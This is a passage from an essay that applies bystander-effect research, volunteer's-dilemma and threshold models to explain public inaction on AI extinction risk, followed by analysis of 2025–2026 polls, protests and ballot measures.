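2. interpret it as a situation in which someone may need help
3. decide that she is personally responsible for helping
4. work out what she can do
5. do it

If she fails at any one of these steps, she does nothing, as EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* explains. Other people can interfere at almost every step. They may distract her from noticing the event, make it look harmless, seem to share the responsibility for it, or make her self-conscious about getting up.

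Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, match the usual explanations to the steps: an unclear situation to the second, diffusion of responsibility to the third, competence to the fourth and fear of embarrassment to the fifth. They also match the influence of other people's behaviour to the third step, but the smoke experiment suggests it can work earlier. A participant who sees two calm companions and decides the smoke is harmless has not refused any responsibility, because she doesn't think there is an emergency.

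### Three causes and how to separate them

Latané and Darley proposed three ways the presence of other people discourages helping: diffusion of responsibility, pluralistic ignorance and fear of being judged. All three can operate at once in an ordinary emergency, but experimenters can partly separate them by controlling what bystanders know about one another.

The seizure experiment is the best evidence for diffusion of responsibility. The students knew how many others were supposedly listening but not how they were reacting, so they could not have been copying anyone's calm. The other listeners also could not see a student leave her room and think she was overreacting. But the experiment does not show which thought held the students back. A student may have believed that somebody had probably gone for help already, which, if true, would have left her nothing to do. Or she may have thought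 that helping was partly the others' job, in which case she might have stayed put even if she knew that nobody had moved.

In one variation, five participants heard that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out, rather than leaving it to the student. Darley and Latané suggested that medical skill made no difference because anybody can walk down a corridor and find the experimenter. With so few participants, this was a very weak test.

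To isolate pluralistic ignorance, researchers need to keep the number of bystanders the same and change how they react. The smoke experiment did this by replacing two of the three ordinary participants with confederates instructed to look calm. At least one person reported the smoke in 38 per cent of the groups of three ordinary participants, while 10 per cent of the participants sitting with confederates reported it. If the three ordinary participants acted independently, the group rate of 38 per cent would mean that each had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting the smoke. Ordinary participants therefore seem to have discouraged one another almost as much as the confederates did, which fits pluralistic ignorance.

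Shared responsibility might also explain it, since one person's report would protect all three. Manning and colleagues describe a better test, a 1973 experiment by Darley, Teger and Lewis in which the bystander effect did not appear when bystanders could communicate. If people held back simply because others could help, communication should not have made so much difference.

The third cause, fear of being judged, is easiest to see when nobody needs help, because then there is no responsibility to share. Ng and Clifton mention an experiment in which people could take a coupon from a limited supply but were less likely to do so when others were present. They may have worried about looking greedy, or they may have concluded from other people's lack of interest that the coupons weren't worth having. Ng and Clifton also cite evidence that embarrassment stops people from telling a colleague that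 he has food in his teeth. In that case people can see the food and are unsure only whether it is polite to mention it.

A more cynical theory is that bystanders only want to avoid blame. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that people in the smoke experiment failed to report something that might have hurt them. The second is that telling people about the bystander effect reduces it, even though it doesn't make others any more likely to blame them. The second reason would be strong if true, but the essay gives no evidence for it.

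### Danger, clarity and friends

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

*The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. The bystander effect was particularly large when the man was small and skinny. Of the participants who were alone, 50 per cent went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those sitting with another apparent participant. When the man was large and brutish, the figures were 44 per cent and 40 per cent, according to The Psychologist.

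The researchers had expected this because people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly, and because refusing to help has worse consequences. But people who were alone helped slightly less often when the man was large. Perhaps the extra danger to themselves cancelled out the extra urgency. People with a companion had less to fear, because two people can face a violent man more safely than one. Ng and Clifton give a similar explanation for why the bystander effect can disappear or reverse in violent situations.

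They collected 42 experiments and observational studies and sorted them by type of situation. A bystander effect seemed to occur when people left tips, gave money, picked up dropped objects, reported smoke or answered requests online. The effect was not clear when someone had fallen, been injured, had a medical emergency or been the victim of a crime. The original seizure experiment is an exception, since a man who is choking and says he is about to die is having a medical emergency. He posed no danger to the students, however, so the experiment does not contradict the finding about danger.

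The studies involving money are the closest to charitable giving. At a public event, people in larger groups were less likely to donate to a relief fund. At a steakhouse in Columbus, Ohio, larger parties tipped a smaller percentage, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.22, by which doubling the size of the party would cut the tip percentage by about a seventh. The smaller tips could be ordinary free riding, since each diner may have expected the others to be generous.

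Knowing the other bystanders seems to make people more likely to help in some situations and less likely in others. Popular accounts often say that it makes people help more readily, a claim *Bystander Apathy* repeats from memory. In a 1985 experiment by Harada, which involved a search for a lost contact lens, bystanders who knew each other helped more than strangers when it was clear that someone needed help, and less when it was unclear, according to Ng and Clifton. A friend's calm may be more convincing than a stranger's, so friendship might strengthen the effect of pluralistic ignorance while making it easier to act once everybody recognises the problem.

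### A model based on fear of disapproval

Ng and Clifton also built a mathematical model in which bystanders never think about whose job it is to help. Their example is a passenger on a crowded bus who wonders whether to offer her seat to someone who may be elderly or pregnant. She feels proud if the offer is well received, ashamed if anyone frowns at it, and neither if she stays seated.

Suppose she thinks there is a probability r that any particular person will disapprove. N is the number of witnesses, including her. The people who could disapprove are the other witnesses and the person she wants to help, so there are N of them as well. The chance that at least one of them disapproves is:

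s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If we count her pride as 1 and her shame as x, the expected value of offering the seat is:

v = (1 − s) − sx

She offers it if v is greater than zero. Experiments with money suggest that people feel a loss between 1.5 and 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so Ng and Clifton give x an average of 2. They let x vary between people, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table uses their example of r = 12 per cent. The third column is for someone whose x is exactly 2, and the last column gives the share of all witnesses who would act.

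| Witnesses | Chance that someone disapproves | Value of acting when x = 2 | Share who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.64 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.32 | 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.04 | 64% |
| 4 | 40% | −0.20 | 15% |
| 5 | 47% | −0.42 | 2% |

In this model, a larger crowd discourages people from giving up a seat only because it contains more potential critics. Nobody expects someone else to give up a seat, or takes other people staying seated as a sign that the seat isn't needed.

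Ng and Clifton say that the effect appears even when all the witnesses agree on how appropriate it is to act, so that everyone sees the same 12 per cent risk that any given person will object. If they were all certain that everyone would approve, r would be zero and they would all offer a seat in a crowd of any size. But everyone on the bus might privately think it right to offer the seat and still stay put, if each suspects that a stranger might object.

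In a second version, the witnesses learn from experience. They become more cautious when they meet disapproval or see someone else meet it. A good reception makes them bolder, but this happens more slowly. In the simulations, small groups gradually lost their fear. In groups above a threshold of roughly three to six witnesses, fear grew until many people stopped helping. When no one acts, the witnesses can't learn that the others would have approved.

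The model explains the bus case well, but there is little evidence that it is the right explanation more generally. Most of the 42 studies used only two or three group sizes, so Ng and Clifton did not fit the model to the data. Instead, they compared it informally with three studies that used at least six. It could match the results for tips and the relief fund fairly well, but only if sensitivity to shame varied much more between people than the money experiments suggest. It did not match the results for replies to email requests. Ng and Clifton acknowledge that many of the same results are consistent with a simple model of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person's chance of helping falls in proportion to the number of bystanders.

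The seizure experiment is also hard to explain with the model. Students worried about making fools of themselves, but the other listeners could not see them, and students were still much less likely to help when they believed four others were listening than when they believed no one else was.

### The chance that somebody helps

Most of these experiments measured whether one particular bystander helped, but it matters more to a victim whether anyone helps. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Would I be Helped?*, using surveillance footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, as Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports. The rates were similar in all three countries, and a victim was more likely to get help when more people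 were around.

Footage captures conflicts that bystanders ended before the police heard about them, which police files miss. However, the cameras were in inner-city areas with many bars and nightclubs, and some bystanders had probably been drinking, which may have made them bolder. The results are also correlations, so they can't show that larger crowds caused more helping (PsyPost, *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*). In a follow-up, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) found that people who stepped in had a low risk of becoming victims.

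A finding like this doesn't overturn Latané and Darley's work, though the podcast Skeptoid remarks that it would appear to. A crowd can be likely to include someone who helps even if each person in it is unlikely to help. If ten bystanders each have a one in five chance of stepping in, and decide independently, at least one will step in 89 per cent of the time.

Darley and Latané made the same calculation in 1968. By their figures, the chance that somebody reports the seizure before the man's voice cuts out is about 85 per cent, whether one, two or five people are listening. The larger group was mainly slower to respond. After 45 seconds, a single listener would have gone for help about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have done so.

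*Bystander Apathy* claims that larger groups are less likely to act even collectively, and repeats the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to point at one person when asking for help. The smoke experiment supports the claim, since groups of three were less likely to report the smoke than one person alone. This is probably because the people in the room could see one another. If all three looked calm, they could all mistake the smoke for something harmless. Listeners in separate rooms decide separately, so if one hesitates, another may still go to help. The bystanders in the surveillance footage could also see one another, but a street fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent.

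It is therefore well established that an individual is less likely to help when others are present, especially if the situation is unclear and not dangerous. There is much less evidence for the popular belief that people in crowds don't care and that victims usually go without help. The students who stayed in their rooms were shaking, and most victims in the filmed conflicts got help from several people.

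## Waiting for others when the danger is slow and shared by everyone

The bystander effect is only a partial analogy for how people respond to AI risk. The students who overheard the seizure had six minutes to decide whether to help, while someone worried about AI may have years and can use some of that time to find out what others are doing.

### Problems met alone at a screen

Yudkowsky extended the effect beyond emergencies in a 2009 post, *Collective Apathy and the Internet*. He thought people struggled to respond constructively to problems they found online, perhaps because human instincts for acting together suit small groups who know each other. Someone reading a web page doesn't know who else is reading it, or how many. She can't exchange a glance with the other readers and doesn't depend on them for anything. If she closes the page, nobody sees or blames her.

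This was conjecture, and Yudkowsky left the solution open. But he suggested a few remedies, such as publishing the names and photographs of the first people to help, and telling each helper how many others she had brought in.

Commenters disputed the premise. One pointed out that Reddit users had joined forces over a cat called Dusty, and had sent a stranger enough money to replace her cancelled cruise. Possibly the best-known online campaign, against Scientology, came from a group called Anonymous, so anonymity evidently doesn't stop people from acting. The commenter conceded that these campaigns were responses to single outrageous incidents and took little time, and that the internet was bad at solving problems like world hunger. But online supporters had also stuck with Howard Dean, Barack Obama and Ron Paul through long election campaigns. Another reader thought open-source programmers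 had more or less solved the problem.

These examples show that strangers online can organise, but not that a typical reader helps. If a million people read an appeal and one in a thousand gives $20, the campaign raises $20,000 and looks like a success, even though 99.9 per cent of readers gave nothing. AI risk is also more like world hunger than like the cruise, because no fixed sum would solve it.

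### What carries over to AI

Much of what made people hesitate in the smoke experiment is also true of AI. The signs of danger are ambiguous, and even well-informed people disagree about them. Very many people could help. A worried person sees colleagues and neighbours who look untroubled, and she probably looks untroubled to them.

But the students in the seizure experiment could hear a particular man choking, and they could go and find the experimenter. Nobody can point to a victim of a future extinction, and a person who wants to prevent one has to choose among research groups, campaigns and careers without knowing which will help. She may get stuck at the fourth of Latané and Darley's five steps, working out what she can do, without thinking that the job belongs to someone else.

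*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents, gives some support to the idea that a visible victim matters. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. One proposed explanation is that people can't connect extinction with their own lives. Respondents may also have thought extinction less likely than losing a job, in which case the result mostly reflects people who doubt the risk.

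Having time to think could make people either more or less likely to act. The students could not check whether somebody else had already gone for help, but a person worried about AI can look up who is working on the problem and ask whether they need money, instead of assuming that somebody has dealt with it. On the other hand, the students had to decide within minutes how to respond to a seizure, while people rarely have to decide on any particular day whether to act on AI risk. Even a well-informed person can therefore keep waiting for somebody else to give the time or money.

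### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of waiting as a game called the *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N players decides, without consulting the others, whether to volunteer, which means giving up an amount c. If at least one player volunteers, all N receive a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody volunteers, nobody receives anything.

A player who pays ends up with b − c for certain. A player who holds back gets b for free, unless all the others hold back too. Let q be the probability that any one player holds back. The other N − 1 players all do so with probability q^(N−1), so holding back is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone uses the same q and nobody can gain by changing it, so the two choices must be worth the same:

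b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The table shows what happens when the cost is a tenth of the benefit.

| Players | Chance that each one acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.3 | 10% |

A person in a crowd of 100 hardly ever acts, and the chance that anyone in the crowd acts is lower than the chance that one person alone would. The players gain nothing by waiting, since each ends up on average with b − c, the same as she would have had by acting herself.

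The chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), which is always smaller than c/b. If the volunteer's sacrifice (c) were a millionth of the benefit (b), that chance would be less than one in a million, however large the group. Preventing human extinction would be worth a million times the sacrifice to almost anyone who cares about other people's lives. So if one volunteer could make AI safe, this game would give us very little reason to worry that nobody would volunteer.

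Experiments support only one of the theory's two predictions about group size. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers at all, while the equilibrium predicts the opposite. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this is the usual pattern in such experiments.

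Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, tested whether people in groups help less because they are free riding or just because they feel less responsible. In his experiment, one participant steadily lost money until somebody else paid a fixed amount to stop the loss. Everyone knew exactly how much help the victim needed, so nobody could mistake the situation for a harmless one. Most participants paid immediately when they were the only possible helper, waited several seconds when there were two, and waited longer when there were four. Someone who feels less responsible might not help at all, but has no obvious reason to help late. Campos-Mercade therefore took the delay as evidence that people were hoping somebody else would pay first.

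Victims still did better in larger groups, because about 30 per cent of participants never helped. If groups form at random, the chance that nobody in the group would ever help is 30 per cent with one potential helper, 9 per cent with two and less than 1 per cent with four. Campos-Mercade also cites two experiments with groups of up to 300, in which group size did not affect people's behaviour once the groups were very large. If that holds more widely, a person who shares a problem with all of humanity may be no more passive than one who shares it with a few hundred others.

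Some people would rather help than let someone else do it. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) put people into groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one member a $10 bonus. Anyone with the bonus could volunteer to give up $1 or $4, and the member without one would then receive $10 minus that amount. Only the first volunteer had to pay. In some sessions, the researchers announced at the end who had paid.

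| | $1, anonymous | $1, payer named | $4, anonymous | $4, payer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered at the first possible instant | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Refused even when nobody else could pay | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |

Most of the rest seemed willing to pay as a last resort but preferred to leave it to someone else. Bergstrom and colleagues think the eager minority explains why Wikipedia and blood banks work even though anyone can benefit without contributing. Naming the payer appears to have made more people eager to pay when helping was cheap. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion of publishing helpers' names, though the experiment lasted minutes and the stakes were a few dollars.

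### When one volunteer is not enough

Some people already volunteer to reduce AI risk, but many more are probably needed. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version of the game in which at least k players must volunteer, and those who do lose c even if too few others join them. One player's choice affects the result only if exactly k − 1 of the others volunteer. Her effort is wasted if fewer do and unnecessary if more do. If she cares only about the result, she should volunteer only when the chance that exactly k − 1 others will is greater than c/b, where b is her benefit if enough people volunteer.

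Suppose again that there are 100 players and the cost is a tenth of the benefit, so she should volunteer only if the chance that her help is decisive is above 10 per cent. If the others all volunteer with the same probability and decide independently, that chance is at most 37 per cent when the job takes two volunteers and 14 per cent when it takes ten. When the job takes fifty, the chance is at most 8 per cent, so neither she nor anyone else who reasons this way should volunteer.

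Waiting is also harder to tell from despair when more than one volunteer is needed. If one is enough, a player who learns that nobody else will act has a good reason to act herself, but if fifty are needed, the same news gives her a good reason not to. Everyone can then be stuck doing nothing, each correctly believing that her own contribution would be wasted. Someone who began by waiting for others could come to believe, correctly, that acting is futile, and an observer would see no change in her behaviour.

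A protest or legislative bill works this way because it achieves little until enough people back it. Donations to research are different if each extra $1,000 buys a little more safety regardless of what others give. The main obstacle is then ordinary free riding, the subject of Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a passage that Bergstrom and colleagues quote, Olson concluded that larger groups fall further short of providing the best amount of what their members collectively want, and are less likely to provide any.

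The earlier example shows how strong the temptation to free ride is with AI. If a $1,000 gift lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, it lowers the donor's own risk of death by the same amount. If she cares only about herself and values her life at $10 million, the gift is worth one cent to her. She could agree about the danger and the plan's chance of success and still have no selfish reason to give. A donor who cares about other people's lives has a very good reason to give, so free riding can explain her inaction only if she would rather someone else saved them.

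Olson's critics doubt that large size handicaps a group as much as he claimed. In *Paradox of group size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver and her co-author argue that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. They write that when theory conflicts with empirical research, "the problem usually lies with the theory".

In experiments, larger groups cooperate more in some games and less in others. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports one game in which participants had ten cents each, and every cent they contributed paid half a cent to each member of the group. A cent was worth two cents in total to a group of four and twenty cents to a group of forty, and people contributed more in the larger group. In a many-person prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less as the group grew. Preventing extinction is more like the first game, because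 protecting one person takes nothing from anyone else, and the total benefit grows with the number of people. But choices about ten cents are weak evidence of how people would act when the stakes are that high.

The number of people needed may matter more than the number who could help. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyses groups that succeed only if some fraction of their members make a costly effort. Even with the best possible organisation, a very large group is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how quickly the required fraction shrinks as the group grows. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, by the same economists, shows that when people can join over time, a group of limited size always has some chance of succeeding and some chance of falling short.

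Free riding would do little harm if a few thousand capable researchers could make AI safe, because a small eager minority of the population would be enough. But that minority is too small if safety depends on a law that needs millions of active supporters. Bergstrom and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic, make the same exception for causes that need widespread participation.

### Two nearly identical crowds

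Other people's contributions can also encourage a person to join in. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) assumed that everyone has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before they will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people might start a riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 begins, which is enough for the second person to join, and those two are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still begin, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50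 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to one.

A journalist who visited both crowds might report that the first was furious and the second peaceful, even though 99 of the 100 people in each had the same dispositions. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI, because a city where nobody protests may have nearly as many people willing to protest as one where thousands do. But the example depends on unusually evenly spaced thresholds and on everyone seeing what everyone else does. In practice, most people learn what others are doing only from friends and the news, and nobody knows people's thresholds in advance.

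The threshold model and the volunteer's dilemma make opposite predictions about a person who learns that many others are already helping. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that she becomes less likely to help, because the group needs her less, while the threshold model predicts that she becomes more likely to help if she learns that their number has passed her threshold. Both may be right, but about different actions. A person might skip a phone call that someone else will make, yet refuse to march until she knows others will march with her.

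### Misjudging what other people would do

People who act only when others do have to guess what the others will do, and on climate change they underestimate how many are willing to help. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 out of 100 others in their country would be willing. The average guess was too low in every country surveyed.

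People who guessed that more others would say yes were more likely to say yes themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in the guess. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may assume that others are like them, which would produce the same correlation even if correcting their guesses had no effect on their willingness.

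The guesses might also be better predictions than they look, because saying yes to an interviewer costs nothing. In a separate American sample, people who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than the others did, so the answers are some evidence of willingness to pay. But they don't show that 69 per cent of the world would pay every month, and a respondent who guessed 43 per cent may have been thinking of how many people would pay if they were actually charged.

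This doubt matters less when people guess at one another's opinions. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that 80 to 90 per cent underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change and supported major climate policies. They underestimated support for the policies by nearly half.

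No survey on this scale seems to have asked both kinds of question about AI, so people could be either underestimating or overestimating how many others share their concern. Someone whose colleagues never mention AI risk may think she is the only one who worries about it, while a regular on a forum about AI risk may think half the country agrees with her. Correcting the first person's guess might encourage her to act, but correcting the second person's could well discourage her.

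### The cost of raising the alarm

People misjudge others' concern partly because worried people often keep quiet. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) investigated this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants. They focused on unlikely but very large dangers, where a person who gives a sensible warning will usually appear to have been wrong.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5 per cent chance of a new virus emerging within three years. The virus would kill millions if it emerged, but they could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The researchers told half of them that any warning would carry their name, and the other half that it would be anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

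| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of warning society | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| Concern about being blamed for the warning | 4.12 | 2.90 |

The warning would have been well worth giving. Even if the virus killed only one million people, a 5 per cent chance of it would mean 50,000 expected deaths, so the $10 billion vaccine would cost $200,000 for each expected death it prevented. But there is a 95 per cent chance that the virus never appears and the expert looks like an alarmist who wasted the money.

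In another of the studies, participants imagined warning about a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so the expected harm was roughly the same. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers about warning of dangers from AI. The researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe danger (average rating 3.56) than of a likely but moderate one (2.96), although the questions described both as equally important to prepare for.

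The situations were imagined, and the effect on willingness to warn was moderate. Even participants who had to give their names averaged a little above the midpoint of the scale. Fear of blame is also a poor explanation for not donating, since people can donate privately, but it explains reluctance to advocate publicly much better. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests that people who see real risks from AI are probably afraid to speak up because a false alarm could make the movement less credible when the next danger comes. The essay presents this as a guess, but it is a reasonable one given the AI researchers' answers.

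In a further study, participants were much more willing to warn when others had already done so, because they would not have to take all the blame. Warnings can therefore spread as in Granovetter's crowd, each making the next easier. The first person to speak risks the most blame, and if she stays quiet, many others who agree with her may too.

### Bystanders, free riders and procrastinators

Someone who accepts the danger, the plan and the value of her own contribution may still not act because she feels less responsible in a crowd or is free riding. Or she may have weakness of will (akrasia), and not do a job that she wants to do and thinks is hers.

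People with weak wills find it especially hard to act on slow dangers. Suppose a $1,000 gift does 10 per cent less good if the donor makes it a year later. Putting it off for one day loses about 27 cents' worth of good, which matters less to her than the bother of looking for her bank card. The comparison is almost the same the next day. After a year she has lost $100 worth of good without ever deciding not to give or waiting for anybody else.

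Asking what she would do if nobody else could help separates some of these cases, though not all of them.

| Reason for inaction | Would she act if nobody else could? | What might move her |
|---|---|---|
| She feels less responsible in a crowd | Probably | A request addressed to her personally |
| She is free riding, and one helper is enough | Yes, if success is worth the cost to her | Public credit, or a rule that makes everyone pay |
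| She is free riding, and the job takes many people | No, because her effort would be wasted | Assurance that enough others will join, perhaps through a conditional pledge |
| Her will is weak | Not reliably | A deadline or an automatic monthly payment |

The LessWrong replies described earlier support weakness of will more directly than they support the other two explanations, which they probably understate.

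A free rider may sincerely intend to help if nobody else does. Participants in the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues could see how many of their 30 seconds remained, so they could wait until the last moment to tick a box and volunteer. With AI, nobody knows when the last useful moment to help will be, so a person who waits for it could easily miss it.

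## Public worry and public action over AI in 2025 and 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most American adults were telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. That February, about 300 people had joined a march in London that its organisers called the largest AI safety protest yet. The polls cover far more people than the donors and forum readers discussed earlier, but they mostly measure what people believe and what they want governments to do, and provide much less information about what people have done themselves.

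### How many people see a danger

Public First, a London research firm, ran one of these polls for Politico, questioning 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The subject was in the news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of this within ten years above 10 per cent.

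According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The 63 per cent in the headlines is the sum of these groups. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that these people "say AI could destroy humanity one day", which is a much weaker claim than that it will. One respondent may use "moderate" for a 5 per cent chance and another for 40 per cent, and "one day" could be centuries away.

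The table compares this result with three others. The Yahoo figures come from Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* and SmarterArticles' essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The rest come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

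| Poll | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
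| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in wording probably matter more to these results than any change in alarm over the summer. It is easier to say you are concerned than to call extinction likely, and "somewhat likely" is a mild way to agree. Alarm may have grown, but that can't explain why the share in the oldest poll in the table is almost twice that in the next one.

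Agreeing also requires nothing of respondents, who may never have thought about the question before. In the Yahoo poll, 60 per cent said AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. At least 13 per cent must therefore have predicted both this and the destruction of humanity. Someone could consistently give both answers, since AI might do one and then the other, but so would people who agree with most predictions they hear.

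Answers about policy also depend on the choices offered. When Politico asked people whether to pause AI development or continue it, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, the reason given for pausing was that AI was already good enough, and the reason given for continuing was that advanced AI could bring important benefits. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

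Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September. Fifty-five per cent said slowing AI down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. The other third were unsure or didn't answer. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most Americans evidently want AI development to slow down. A smaller share expect AI to kill everyone, and that share is much harder to measure.

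### Voters who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

The Argument's poll comes closest to measuring the gap between believing in the danger and treating it as important. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The Argument reports that 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

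This leaves about 2 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI, or 7 in every 100 of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else, about 5 in 100 ranked AI, so expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to a voter's priorities. The published percentages are rounded, so the 7 could be as low as 4 or as high as 11, but even 11 in 100 is very few.

The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who could name only two issues may have put AI third. Someone who thinks AI will probably end humanity in 150 years can also reasonably worry more about this year's rent. Like the lawmakers with more urgent problems, she is neither convinced that success is impossible nor waiting for others to act.

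Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. His team's evidence is that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. This fits the earlier finding that messages about jobs and children mobilise people better than messages about extinction, though two industries are weak evidence.

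In a Gallup survey of March 2026, 61 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about healthcare, and AI was not among the 16 subjects. The SmarterArticles essay similarly concludes from this that people don't volunteer AI as a concern. But if Gallup asked people to rate a fixed list, nobody could have chosen AI, so its absence reflects only Gallup's choice of subjects.

### Marches and other visible action

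Two campaign groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, led the London march on 28 February 2026 through King's Cross, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SmarterArticles puts the turnout at about 300 but doesn't explain how the marchers were counted. If that is right, there was about one marcher for every 30,000 Londoners. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, was still encouraged, because every protest the group held was bigger than the last.

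The essay compares this number with the 53 per cent of Americans in the Yahoo poll, but the marchers were in another country and marched six months before the warnings that made the news in September. The turnout in New York is a fairer comparison. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of supporters of AI restrictions outside City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, captioned as "a small group".

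National polls reach too few marchers to show how they differ from people who stay at home. If one person in 30,000 marches, a random sample of 2,000 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including even one. Pollsters could still ask about more common actions, such as writing to a legislator. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists every AI question from two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, and none covers whether people have donated, protested or contacted a politician.

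In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent between February–March and June–July, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent. A quiet boycott could explain both changes, but so could the school holidays, especially as daily use fell most among people under 30.

Politicians were more visible than the public that autumn. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Less than two weeks later, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a forum in Washington that called for much stronger control of AI. Some well-known people had taken up the cause, but we can't tell from these events how many ordinary people supported it.

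### The November 2026 elections

SmarterArticles published its essay on 12 October and asked in the headline why nobody had acted. On 3 November, American voters in dozens of places approved limits on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) says that 40 of 41 such measures passed, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) says that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

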